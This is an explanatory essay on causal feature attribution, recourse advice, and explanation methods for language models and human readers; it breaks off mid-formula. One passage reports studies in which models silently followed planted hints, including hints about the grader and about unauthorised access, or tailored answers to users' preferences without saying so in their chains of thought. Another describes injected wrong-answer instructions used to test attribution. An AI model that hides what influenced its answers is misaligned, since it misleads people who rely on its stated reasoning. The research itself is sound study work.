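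Sometimes the order is obvious, as when age comes before education or one moment of a recording comes before the next. Frye and colleagues used the order of time to explain a model that detected epileptic seizures from one second of brain activity, recorded in 178 steps. After 25 steps, the asymmetric values had fallen by a factor of about 100, so the later steps added little. To check this, the researchers trained separate models on recordings of different lengths and found that their accuracies closely matched the running totals of the attributions. This check compared the attributions with measured accuracy on real data, but it tested how much each step helps prediction, not what causes seizures.

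When the causal order of the variables is unknown, software can try to learn it. The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, starts by linking every pair of variables. It removes the link between two variables if they are independent, or become independent once some other variables are known. It then looks for patterns that show the direction of the remaining links.

One such pattern is in the diabetes example. Breakfast and diabetes are independent, but among people with the same glucose reading they are related. That happens when two causes share an effect, so both arrows must point to glucose. Most other patterns are ambiguous. Suppose that A and C are related, but not among people with the same value of B. Any of these graphs would produce that:

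- A → B → C
- A ← B ← C
- A ← B → C

With data on only income and spending, the algorithm can find a link but not its direction, and more records wouldn't help. Extra assumptions can sometimes determine the direction. For example, one algorithm that Martin and Haufe used can find the directions if all the relationships are linear and the noise isn't normally distributed. It can't do this if spending is exactly half of income, because then there is no noise.

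Hidden confounders can also mislead the PC algorithm, which assumes there are none. If people in expensive cities both earn and spend more, and the bank doesn't record the city, income and spending will be correlated even if neither affects the other. The algorithm may then draw a false arrow from income to spending. Even if income does affect spending, the hidden variable can make the effect look larger or smaller than it is.

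Experiments can show whether income affects spending, spending affects income, or a third factor such as city affects both. If a researcher raises the pay of randomly chosen people and they then spend more than the others, where they live can't explain the difference. To find out whether spending also affects income, the researcher would need a second experiment that changes spending. The results would still be averages, and a particular applicant might save the whole raise. A bank can hardly assign incomes at random, but it could vary things it controls, such as credit limits.

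### Learning the graph from data

*Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines feature attribution with a causal graph learned by the PC algorithm. A second algorithm estimates how strongly each feature affects the outcome. When several graphs fit the data, it produces several possible effects, and Causal SHAP uses their mean, which may not match the effect in any of the graphs. For example, if the effect is 10 in one graph and 0 in another, Causal SHAP uses 5.

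Causal SHAP then works much like causal Shapley values. It draws hidden features from their usual distribution if they have no causes in the graph, and otherwise predicts them from their causes by linear regression plus noise. Afterwards it multiplies each feature's attribution by that feature's share of the total causal effect:

γᵢ = |Wᵢ| / (|W₁| + … + |W_d|)

Wᵢ is the estimated effect of feature i on the outcome through all paths. Finally, the software rescales the attributions so that they add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

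In one artificial test, smoking and stress raised the risk of lung cancer and also made people drink more coffee, which had no effect on the risk. KernelSHAP gave coffee an attribution of 1.95, and Causal SHAP gave it 0. The model almost certainly did use coffee, since another interventional method gave it 1.82. The zero would therefore mislead an engineer who wanted to know what the model computes, and the rescaling would hide the gap by giving coffee's share to the other features.

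Ng and colleagues took their reference values from ordinary SHAP on a reduced set of features, leaving out features that other features influence. The reference values were 5.22 for smoking and 0.25 for stress, and Causal SHAP came very close, with 5.35 and 0.26. In a second artificial test, on heart disease, it gave sleep 2.24 instead of 3.64. The PC algorithm had found the correct graph in both tests, so neither shows how Causal SHAP performs when the graph is wrong.

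For real data, they used records of 368 people in a study of irritable bowel syndrome and about 22,900 in one of colorectal cancer. The true graphs were unknown. The researchers instead added features to the model in order of attribution and measured how well it told the patients apart as they did so, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Method | Irritable bowel syndrome | Colorectal cancer |
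|---|---|---|
| Causal SHAP | 0.859 ± 0.023 | 0.627 ± 0.019 |
| Conditional values | 0.859 ± 0.024 | 0.624 ± 0.013 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.855 ± 0.028 | 0.626 ± 0.015 |
| Asymmetric values | 0.823 ± 0.036 | 0.618 ± 0.017 |

The margins are standard deviations over five runs, and Causal SHAP's lead over the next-best method is far smaller than any of them. The test also rewards features that help the model predict, whether or not they cause the disease, so it can't show that Causal SHAP's attributions are more causal than KernelSHAP's.

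### From explanation to advice

A refused applicant may care less about attributions than about what to do next. Researchers call the actions that would reverse an unfavourable decision algorithmic recourse. A counterfactual explanation seems to provide them, but it only describes a different application that the model would accept. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, show how the two can differ with a lender that approves a loan once this sum reaches $225,000:

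salary + 5 × bank balance

Suppose a model approves applicants whose salary plus five times their bank balance is at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 scores $200,000. A counterfactual search might find that she needs either a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. If she saves 30% of any raise, however, each extra dollar of salary adds $1 to her score directly and $1.50 through her savings, so a raise of $10,000 is enough. The search produced a raise of $25,000 because it held her balance fixed.

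Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the cheapest action instead of the nearest acceptable application. To predict the result of an action, the software goes through three steps:

1. Find what is particular to the applicant. Thirty per cent of her salary is $22,500, so $2,500 of her balance comes from something else.
2. Set the feature that she would change, here her salary to $85,000.
3. Recalculate the features that depend on it. Her balance becomes $25,500 plus the same $2,500, or $28,000.

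A counterfactual explanation is reliable as advice if none of the features it changes affects any other feature. Otherwise, following it can require larger changes than necessary or fail to produce the intended result. Karimi and colleagues give the example of rice farmers who move to higher ground because a model predicts better yields there. The search for a counterfactual ignored that higher ground is also colder, so the predicted yield may not improve.

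The type of action also matters. If the applicant borrows money from her family, she adds to her balance and can keep saving as before. A greenhouse, by contrast, cuts the link between altitude and temperature. Some features, such as a credit score, can change only as a result of other changes, so the software shouldn't recommend changing them directly but should let them change as other features change.

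In a test on German credit records, a model classed a 32-year-old man who had asked for $1,938 over 24 months as a risk. The advice from the counterfactual method was to wait six years. The advice from the causal method was to wait one year and ask for $800 less. The causal method predicted that these changes would also shorten the loan by two months. For 50 refused applicants, the counterfactual advice required on average 39% more effort than the causal advice with one type of model and 65% more with another. The records were real, but Karimi and colleagues assumed the causal graph, fitted its equations by linear regression, chose the measure of effort and did not test the advice by having anyone follow it.

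The method also assumes no hidden confounders. Suppose careful people tend to earn more and save more, and a raise by itself would lead the applicant to save only 10% of it. After her $10,000 raise, she would have $26,000 in the bank and reach $215,000, so the lender would refuse her again. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, cites a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without knowing the full causal model. If only the causal graph is known, a method can still look for actions that will probably work.

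Even a perfect causal model doesn't guarantee that the advice is good for the applicant or the bank, because the search requires only that the model's decision changes. In the income and spending example, if earning more and spending more take equal effort, the easiest way to get a loan is to spend more, which doesn't improve repayment. To prevent this, the bank would have to add the condition that the action also improves repayment, so it would need to know what causes repayment as well as how the features affect one another.

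### The price in assumptions and time

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight versions of Shapley values for Feedzai, a company that detects fraud. They left out causal versions because these need assumptions or models of the data that are "often incompatible with the low-latency, high-throughput requirements of production tabular systems". Such systems may have only milliseconds to respond. The researchers didn't report timing any causal method, so this is a judgement by people who run such systems.

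Software can reuse the same background rows for every coalition when it computes interventional values, but for causal values it has to draw new hidden features for each coalition, in causal order. With the same settings as for KernelSHAP, the bank would need 210,800 draws in addition to the 2.1 seconds of model evaluations. Heskes and colleagues say that causal values take about as much computation as conditional ones, and that both can take considerably more than interventional ones.

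Causal SHAP took 366 seconds to explain the bowel syndrome data, but less than two seconds to learn the graph and the strengths of its arrows. Each explanation took about one second if that time covers all 368 people, or about five if it covers only the 74 in the test set, and both are far more than the bank's 50 milliseconds.

Training alone is a problem for cc-Shapley values because the method fits two models for every combination of a feature and a set of other features. The bank's 30 features give about 16 billion such combinations. Martin and Haufe leave faster approximations to later work.

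Asymmetric values can reduce the number of coalitions to score. In the census example, only 271 of the 4,096 possible coalitions occur when four features must come before the other eight. If the bank knew the complete order of its 30 features, it would need 31 scores instead of a billion. Each score is still conditional, so the bank would have to model how the features depend on one another.

An amortised explainer could probably avoid most of the delay for causal Shapley values. FastSHAP's training needs only a score for each coalition, which the bank could compute from an assumed graph. The slow draws would happen during training, and each applicant's explanation would take a single pass. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used amortised explainers for all eight versions, including conditional values. But the graph would become part of the trained explainer. If the bank later found that an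 arrow pointed the wrong way, it would have to retrain the explainer, and the attributions it had already sent out would be wrong.

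## Do the same limits hold for large language models?

A large language model continues a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Suppose the bank gives such a model the refused applicant's whole file, 1,000 words of letters, statements and staff notes, and the model recommends refusing the loan. The bank could explain the recommendation by computing how much each word contributed to it, passing on the reasons the model wrote, or examining the numbers the network computed while processing the file.

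### Attributions to words in the prompt

Engineers can treat the words in a language model's prompt, the text it receives, as features. An attribution then describes how each word affected the probability of the answer. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), for example, measures how the logarithm of this probability changes when parts of the prompt are masked. Writing the answer takes one forward pass, or run through the network, per token, but once the answer exists, a single pass gives the probability of all its tokens.

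*TracLLM* (2025) reports times for Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model. Leaving out one 100-word passage at a time took 192 seconds for documents of about 11,000 words, or roughly 1.7 seconds per pass. If the time shrinks in proportion to the length, a pass over the applicant's file takes about 0.15 seconds. The estimates for her file are then:

| Method | Passes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out each of ten passages in turn | 11 | 1.7 seconds |
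| Fit a linear model to 64 random selections of passages | 64 | 10 seconds |
| Leave out each word in turn | 1,001 | 2.5 minutes |
| Exact Shapley values for ten passages | 1,024 | 2.6 minutes |
| KernelSHAP for single words, default sample | 4,048 | 10 minutes |

Computing exact Shapley values for individual words would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ passes, a number with 302 digits. Real software would be somewhat faster than the table suggests, because it can process several prompts at once and deleting passages shortens the prompts. Larger models would be slower.

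Software can also reuse computation when prompts begin with the same text. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) puts the part that varies at the end of the prompt, so the model processes the shared beginning only once. This helps less with the applicant's file, because when the first paragraph changes, the model has to process everything after it again.

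*llmSHAP* (2025) describes a way to evaluate fewer coalitions. The software computes Shapley values within a small window of neighbouring passages, leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged, and moves the window along. With windows of three passages, the applicant's file needs 64 calls instead of 1,024. But if two distant passages mention the same missed payment, both may seem unimportant, because when the software removes one, the other is still in the prompt.

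Leaving out one passage at a time has the same weakness. In one of the tests in *TracLLM*, researchers inserted an instruction to give a certain wrong answer at five random places in each document. They then checked how many of the passages that each method picked out really contained the instruction:

| Method | Time | Correct picks |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model which passages it relied on | 2.2 seconds | 22% |
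| Show the model each passage alone | 4.2 seconds | 94% |
| Gradient | 8.8 seconds | 6% |
| Leave out each passage in turn | 192 seconds | 17% |
| TracLLM | 404 seconds | 94% |
| Linear model, 500 selections | 411 seconds | 72% |
| Shapley values, five random orders | 456 seconds | 68% |

Removing one copy of the instruction left four others, so the answer hardly changed. Showing the model one passage at a time worked well because each copy was enough by itself. This method would fail if one passage gave Bob's favourite phrase and another told the model to output it. TracLLM, which is meant to handle such cases, scores large groups of passages together, keeps the most important groups, splits them in half and repeats. In this test, it took almost a hundred times as long as showing the passages one at a time and was no more accurate.

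Gradients avoid most of the repeated passes. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) timed several methods on film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B. Reading the model's attention weights took 0.31 seconds per review, a plain gradient took 0.63, integrated gradients took 6.45, and value zeroing, which needs many forward passes, took 45.2. On one measure of faithfulness, attention weights scored 0.735 and value zeroing 0.721. The plain gradient scored 0.704, slightly below the 0.707 for random scores.

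Integrated gradients did best on that measure, at 0.745. However, *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) finds that they perform poorly for language models because nearly all the attribution falls on the first few tokens. The method works well only if the inputs between the reference and the real prompt resemble those the model knows, according to the paper, but points halfway between a blank and a word don't correspond to any text.

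Liang and colleagues also work backwards through the network, but they multiply each token's slope by how far masking moves its internal representation, which gives a positive or negative score. In tests of finding a planted fact in a long text, their method recovered 6 to 24 percentage points more of the relevant tokens than FlashTrace, an earlier method.

Checking such attributions takes many passes too. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that read both images and text, removes tokens in at most 20 groups because removing them one at a time would take one pass per token. A bank that uses a supplier's model over the internet usually can't compute gradients. If the supplier doesn't reveal probabilities either, the bank has to generate a new answer for every altered prompt and compare it with the original.

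### Reasons that the model writes

Many language models write a chain of thought, which works through the problem before the final answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models whose typical chains ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens. At 50 tokens per second, these would take 17 to 76 seconds to generate. The bank would have to wait this long for the recommendation anyway, so using the chain of thought as an explanation adds no delay.

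It is harder to tell whether the written reasons are faithful. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which the AI company Anthropic published in 2025, tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. According to Young, the hints included a supposed expert's opinion and an answer key hidden in the question's formatting. If a hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

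Young repeated the test with newer models on 498 questions, each with and without a hint. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the suggested wrong answer. Its chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently better. The type of hint made a large difference:

| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
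| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question contain this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% |

These results don't show that language models have become more faithful since Anthropic's study. Young also tested DeepSeek-R1 and got 74.8%, compared with 39% in Anthropic's study, probably because the hints were more explicit, the judging was more lenient and the model may have been updated. The judging method can change the score a great deal, as two ways of judging the same chains from Qwen3.5-27B gave 68.3% and 98.9%.

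An applicant might see only the final answer, which would reveal little about the hint's influence. Young searched for words related to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the information. A simpler reason may be that the questions asked for exactly one choice, which left little reason to discuss the hint in the answer.

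In practice, a misleading cue may be buried in a document that the model looks up. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on questions such as whether a county should resettle refugees. They gave each model a cue about the user's political or other preferences, either as a summary or as raw material such as emails, and delivered it through either the user's message or a software tool. They checked whether the chain of thought stated a decision to adapt the answer to the user.

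With every model, the chain was less likely to state this decision when the cue came through a tool, even though the text was identical. Averaged over summaries and raw material, the difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Chains were also less likely to state the decision when the model had to infer the preference from raw material.

A low rate is less worrying if the answers seldom follow the cue in the first place. Gema and colleagues therefore also calculated:

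share following the cue silently = share following the cue × (1 − share of those whose chain states the decision)

This share was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for cues from tools than for cues in the user's message. Instructing the models to name the source of every relevant fact narrowed the gap for seven models and widened it for four. For some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because silent adaptation became more common when the cue was in the user's message.

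Some of these answers may have matched the preference by coincidence, in which case the cue had no effect and there was no decision to report. Each scenario came with one of two opposite preferences, and only 43% to 58% of answers matched the one in the cue. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cases where the model didn't commit to an answer without the cue, but that can't rule out coincidence.

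Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the whole approach. A short text can't list everything that influenced a network's output, so leaving out a hint may make the chain of thought incomplete without making the rest of it false. They tested whether such chains still affect the answer. For the probability p of the suggested answer, they calculated two effects, averaged over many questions:

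direct effect = p(hint, original chain) − p(no hint, original chain)

indirect effect = p(no hint, chain written with the hint) − p(no hint, original chain)

Suppose the applicant's file contains a note in which a clerk calls her unreliable. Without the note, the probability of refusal is 0.2. If the bank adds the note but keeps the chain of thought the model wrote without it, the probability rises to 0.3, a direct effect of 0.1. If the bank removes the note but inserts the chain of thought the model wrote after reading it, the probability is 0.7, an indirect effect of 0.5. The note therefore affects the decision mostly through the written reasons, even if they never mention it.

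When the hint was a professor's opinion, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect for all three of their smaller models on all three sets of questions, so the chains were not just stories made up after the model had settled on an answer. Zaman and Srivastava also generated many chains for each question. With one model, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned the professor was close to 90%, but generating more chains hardly helped when the hint was hidden in the formatting. The automatic judge missed about two thirds of the mentions of the hint, and most of the mentions it reported were false alarms.

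The objection is right about what "unfaithful" should mean, but it doesn't help the applicant much. She would receive a single chain of thought, which might include the claim that her income looks unstable but omit that the clerk's note led the model to look for problems. The bank could detect the note's influence by deleting it and rerunning the model several times, but only if someone suspected the note. Engineers had the same difficulty with the hospital tags on X-rays.

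### Switching an internal feature off

Inside the network, each token is represented by a long list of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites such a list as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers name a pattern by looking at the texts in which it is strongest. They also call these patterns features, but they are internal to the network, unlike inputs such as income or debt.

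If a feature is strong whenever a text mentions Texas, it may still have no effect on the answer. To find out, researchers switch it off, which they call ablation:

1. Run the model up to a chosen layer and convert the activations into internal features.
2. Set one feature to zero.
3. Convert the features back into activations and let the model finish.
4. Compare the output with that of a run in which the software made both conversions but changed nothing.

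The comparison in step 4 is necessary because the conversion loses some information, which can itself change the output. Any remaining difference is the effect of removing the feature. Researchers can also strengthen a feature, which they call steering.

Each test takes one extra forward pass, so testing a dictionary of 32,768 features on the applicant's file would take about 80 minutes at 0.15 seconds per pass. Attributions would be a useful shortcut if they predicted which features matter. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, published in October 2026, tested this on GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019. The researchers trained a small classifier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using GPT-2's internal features, and used SHAP to explain the classifier. They then changed those features in GPT-2 and measured how this shifted the odds of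 "wonderful" against "awful" as the next word.

For 116 features, the correlation between the size of SHAP's attributions and the size of the interventions' effects on GPT-2 was between 0.26 and 0.28. The signs of the attributions were not reliably related to the direction of the effects. One reason may be that SHAP explained the classifier rather than GPT-2. The classifier was right only about three quarters of the time, and it may have relied on features that GPT-2 doesn't use to choose the next word.

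The researchers also created sentence pairs in which they knew what had changed. They either added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence or deleted the one emotional word from a sentence. They then checked whether SHAP ranked the internal features that had changed above those that hadn't. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen changed feature ranks above a randomly chosen unchanged one, so 0.5 is guessing:

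| Edit | SHAP for the individual sentence | SHAP averaged over many sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Clause added | 0.792 | 0.792 |
| Word deleted | 0.520 | 0.509 |

SHAP recovered the added sentiment fairly well but performed close to chance on deletions, even though GPT-2's output moved in the expected direction for 77% of them. The researchers suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly, so no single one stands out. An engineer who finds no important feature therefore can't conclude that a missing word had no effect.

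The result for additions is also less impressive than it looks, because the averaged attributions, which are the same for every sentence, did just as well as those for the individual sentence. SHAP may only have identified features that relate to sentiment in general. The test covered one small model, one layer and one task, so it provides little evidence about how SHAP would perform on the much larger models in use today.

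### Descriptions of internal activity in English

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) uses an experiment at Anthropic as its standard for a good explanation. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An internal feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the original feature hadn't represented Texas, replacing it should not have changed the answer in this way.

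Such experiments take a lot of work for every prompt. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed at Anthropic, produce explanations with much less work. One adapted copy of the language model, the verbaliser, turns the activations h for a token into a few short English phrases. Another copy, the reconstructor, produces an estimate ĥ of the activations from these phrases alone. Training minimises the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

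The verbaliser is as large as the model it describes, and each description covers only one token at one layer. If each description takes one second to write, describing the roughly 1,300 tokens in the applicant's file would take more than 20 minutes.

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the description identifies the right activations. Suppose the description reads "active on words like 'sorry' and 'unfortunately'; the model is deciding to soften bad news". The first half may be enough to reconstruct the activations. Because the score measures only the reconstruction, a false account of what the activations do could score as well as a true one. Researchers could test the second half by switching off or changing the activations and checking whether the model's answer changes as the description predicts.

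Some of Anthropic's results support this. When the researchers removed individual claims about the prompt from the descriptions, they found that true claims helped reconstruction more than false ones. But false claims close to the topic helped more than unrelated ones, so the score depends on closeness to the topic as well as truth. The rate of invented details also didn't fall during training. These tests covered only claims about the text the model had read, not claims about what the model was doing with it.

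One objection is that the wording does affect the model. When Claude was about to end a line of verse with "rabbit", the researchers changed the description to "mouse" and added the resulting difference to the model's activations. The line then ended with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept this result but answer that the new word only selected different activations. The change in the model's output showed the role of those activations, not the reconstruction score.

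Their argument shows that the score can't guarantee that an explanation is correct, but not how often the explanations are wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't claim the score can do this, and they treat the descriptions as hypotheses to check by other means. In one case, descriptions suggested that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was treating an English speaker as Russian. The researchers searched the training data and found translated prompts with untranslated answers. Šekrst and Geld worry more about claims that nobody can check in this way, such as the claim that a model believes it is being tested. They propose reporting what identifies the activations separately from what the activations supposedly do, and calling the second a hypothesis until an intervention confirms it.

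### Causes in the model and causes in the world

Intervening on internal features can establish that a particular part of the network's activity caused its output, which an attribution can't do. But replacing the features for Texas with those for California only showed what caused the model's answer, and gave no evidence about causes in the world outside the model.

With a loan, it is easier to confuse what causes the model's decision with what causes missed payments. Suppose a bank switches off the model's internal feature for overdrafts, and the model then recommends approving an applicant it had refused. The bank now knows that this feature contributed to the refusal. It still doesn't know whether overdrafts cause missed payments, by leaving people with less money after fees, or whether a confounder such as irregular wages causes both.

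Unlike attributions, a language model's explanation can also make a causal claim about borrowers, such as "frequent overdrafts make it harder to keep up with repayments". Tests with hints can show whether the overdrafts in the file influenced the recommendation, and ablation can show which internal features were involved, but neither tests whether the claim is true. To test that, the bank could waive overdraft fees for randomly chosen customers and see whether they miss fewer payments than the rest.

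## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

An explanation can describe a model faithfully and still not help the person who reads it. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to compare the decisions people make with the explanation to those they make without it.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues did this for Feedzai. Their 37 participants reviewed cases from five datasets: card payments from a real fraud system, two sets of credit records, census records, and pregnant women's health measurements. For each case, they saw the features and a risk score from either logistic regression or a gradient-boosted model. Most cases also included a bar chart of the four largest attributions, with short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". Cases without an explanation served as the control. Participants then decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate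 or strong, and marked any explanation as clear or confusing.

The eight versions of Shapley values in the study differed only in how the software filled in the hidden features. The table gives their effects over 3,735 reviews:

| Source of the hidden features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for every feature | 1.04 (0.71–1.52) | 1.20 (0.94–1.53) | 0.57 (0.46–0.70) |
| Each feature's average | 1.05 (0.71–1.55) | 1.49 (1.16–1.91) | 1.17 (0.93–1.48) |
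| Even draws from a fixed range | 0.84 (0.58–1.22) | 1.02 (0.79–1.31) | 0.79 (0.63–0.99) |
| Random real cases (interventional) | 0.76 (0.53–1.09) | 1.11 (0.87–1.42) | 1.18 (0.94–1.49) |
| A separate random case for each feature | 1.19 (0.81–1.74) | 1.20 (0.92–1.56) | 1.52 (1.19–1.94) |
| Cases with similar revealed values (conditional) | 0.99 (0.68–1.44) | 1.58 (1.23–2.02) | 1.23 (0.98–1.54) |
| Altered cases that reach a target output | 1.02 (0.69–1.50) | 1.55 (1.20–2.00) | 1.25 (0.97–1.61) |
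| Cases with outputs in a chosen range | 0.79 (0.54–1.15) | 1.30 (1.02–1.65) | 0.68 (0.54–0.86) |

These are odds ratios, where 1 means no effect. If people get 80% of cases right, their odds of a correct decision are 4 to 1, and an odds ratio of 1.5 would raise those odds to 6 to 1. Accuracy and confidence are compared with having no explanation, and clarity with the average explanation. The brackets show 95% intervals, calculated here from the study's standard errors.

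Every interval for accuracy includes 1, so no version reliably made people better or worse at the task. Confidence clearly rose with three versions. The interval for a fourth, in the last row, only just excludes 1, which could easily happen by chance among eight comparisons. The paper's abstract calls the rise in confidence consistent, and all eight estimates are above 1, but interventional values, which most software computes, had little measurable effect.

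The intervals for accuracy are also wide. If participants were right 80% of the time without an explanation, their accuracy could have been between 68% and 81% with interventional values, and between 76% and 87% when each hidden feature was drawn from a separate case. The study therefore found no improvement, but its results don't rule out one large enough to matter to a bank.

The median review took 16% longer (7% to 26%) with explanations that used zeros for the hidden features than with no explanation. Participants became much faster with each case they reviewed, and this effect of practice was larger than the slowdown.

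### Good test scores and confused readers

The study also checked whether the usual tests of explanation quality predict what people find useful. In one test, the software removes features in order of importance and measures how quickly the model's certainty falls. The version with zeros did best, but participants found it the least clear. The version in the last row did best on the reverse test, where the model's certainty should return quickly as the software puts the features back in order. It also concentrated the attribution on the fewest features, which many researchers expect to make an explanation easier to read, yet participants found it the second least clear.

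Oliveira e Silva and colleagues then compared individual cases, adjusting for case difficulty and participant experience. None of the standard measures was associated with higher clarity or confidence. Confidence was lower when explanations concentrated on a few features. The display may partly account for this, because it showed four bars whether the remaining attribution was spread over two features or fifty. Participants never had to read a long list, so the study couldn't show whether a short one would have saved them effort.

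The attributions weren't equally accurate either. All of them came from amortised explainers, so that every version took the same time to compute. The explainer's top feature matched that of a slower KernelSHAP calculation in 80% of cases for interventional values, 63% for conditional values and 53% for the version with altered cases. The last two versions raised confidence the most. Participants couldn't have known that the largest bar was often on the wrong feature.

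### Confidence and automation bias

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see the rise in confidence without a rise in accuracy as a serious risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system even when it is wrong. The risk is plausible, since an analyst who feels sure is less likely to ask a colleague or look for more evidence. But the rise in confidence doesn't show that participants repeated more of the model's mistakes. A direct test would compare how often they agreed with wrong scores with and without an explanation. Much more agreement should have lowered accuracy on those cases, but the paper reports accuracy only for all cases together. The researchers have published the individual reviews, so others could make this comparison.

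Participants made more mistakes when the model's score was further from the truth. This could be because they followed the model or because those cases were misleading for everybody. Their confidence fell when the model was uncertain, so they were not blindly confident.

Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts. Many of the others knew machine learning well, but on four of the five datasets, fewer than one participant in seven claimed to know the subject. The professionals reviewed a typical case about 12% faster and were no more accurate, with an odds ratio of 0.94 (0.66–1.34). That is weak evidence of how experts perform in their own field, because the figure combines all five datasets, including one about pregnancies, a subject fraud analysts have no special knowledge of.

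Experience may still protect people in their own field. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation of breast imaging with 20 trainee radiologists, the odds of automation bias were about 90% lower among those with more training. The size of this effect is very uncertain because there were so few trainees, and they read written descriptions instead of images.

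An explanation can also reassure people simply by being there. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) included a check for this in a small experiment. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the contributions among the features and showed the results to clinicians without telling them about the shuffling. If shuffled explanations raise confidence as much as real ones, the content of the explanation can't be the reason. The Feedzai study had no such condition, so it can't separate the effect of a good explanation from the effect of seeing any bar chart.

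### Clinicians with a biased model

An earlier trial directly tested whether explanations protect people from a bad model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

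They first diagnosed two patients without a model and were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw six patients with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from one that the researchers had systematically biased. Chance decided whether a clinician also saw explanations based on the X-ray images. The table shows how accuracy changed from the 73.0%, in percentage points:

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
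|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, explanations recovered 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the true benefit could be zero. Even at the top of the interval, clinicians would have been about four points less accurate than with no model.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, such as signs of low bone density in patients over 80. Bone density has nothing to do with pneumonia, so the highlighting could have warned the clinicians about the model's bias, but they mostly didn't act on it. People who judged dog-breed classifiers with planted signals had the same trouble, but these clinicians were trained and were looking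 at the kind of image they see at work.

This trial provides stronger evidence about harm than the Feedzai study because the researchers deliberately biased some predictions and reported accuracy on those separately. However, it used written cases, and clinicians treating real patients can order another test and have more to lose from a mistake. The trial ended in January 2023 and covers only one style of explanation.

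### Trials in which explanations helped

In most newer studies, a good model helps people and the explanation adds little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reviews 51 studies and rates only eight as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% when they also had SmoothGrad heatmaps. The improvement from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant.

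*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025) had clinicians estimate how far pregnancies had progressed, first alone, then with a model's prediction, and finally with an explanation as well. The predictions reduced their error. The explanations made no significant difference to how much clinicians relied on the model or trusted it. Their confidence rose again, but this could be due to practice, since everyone saw the explanations last. Clinicians who found the explanations helpful became more confident about some cases and less confident about others. This is more encouraging than a general rise, because an explanation should lower confidence in a doubtful prediction.

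Another of the eight low-risk studies had a positive result. It showed 118 people one of three kinds of explanation each, and those who saw counterfactual images scored higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction than those who saw explanations from LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation. But the participants weren't medical experts, and greater trust is good only if the model is reliable.

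*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a gain in accuracy itself. The important difference from the trial with biased models is that all the advice in this study was correct. A little algebra shows why that matters. Suppose a decision has two options, the model is right with probability p, and people follow it with probability r when it is right and w when it is wrong. Then:

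accuracy = p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − w)

Now suppose an explanation is merely persuasive and raises both r and w by the same amount t. Accuracy changes by:

(2p − 1) × t

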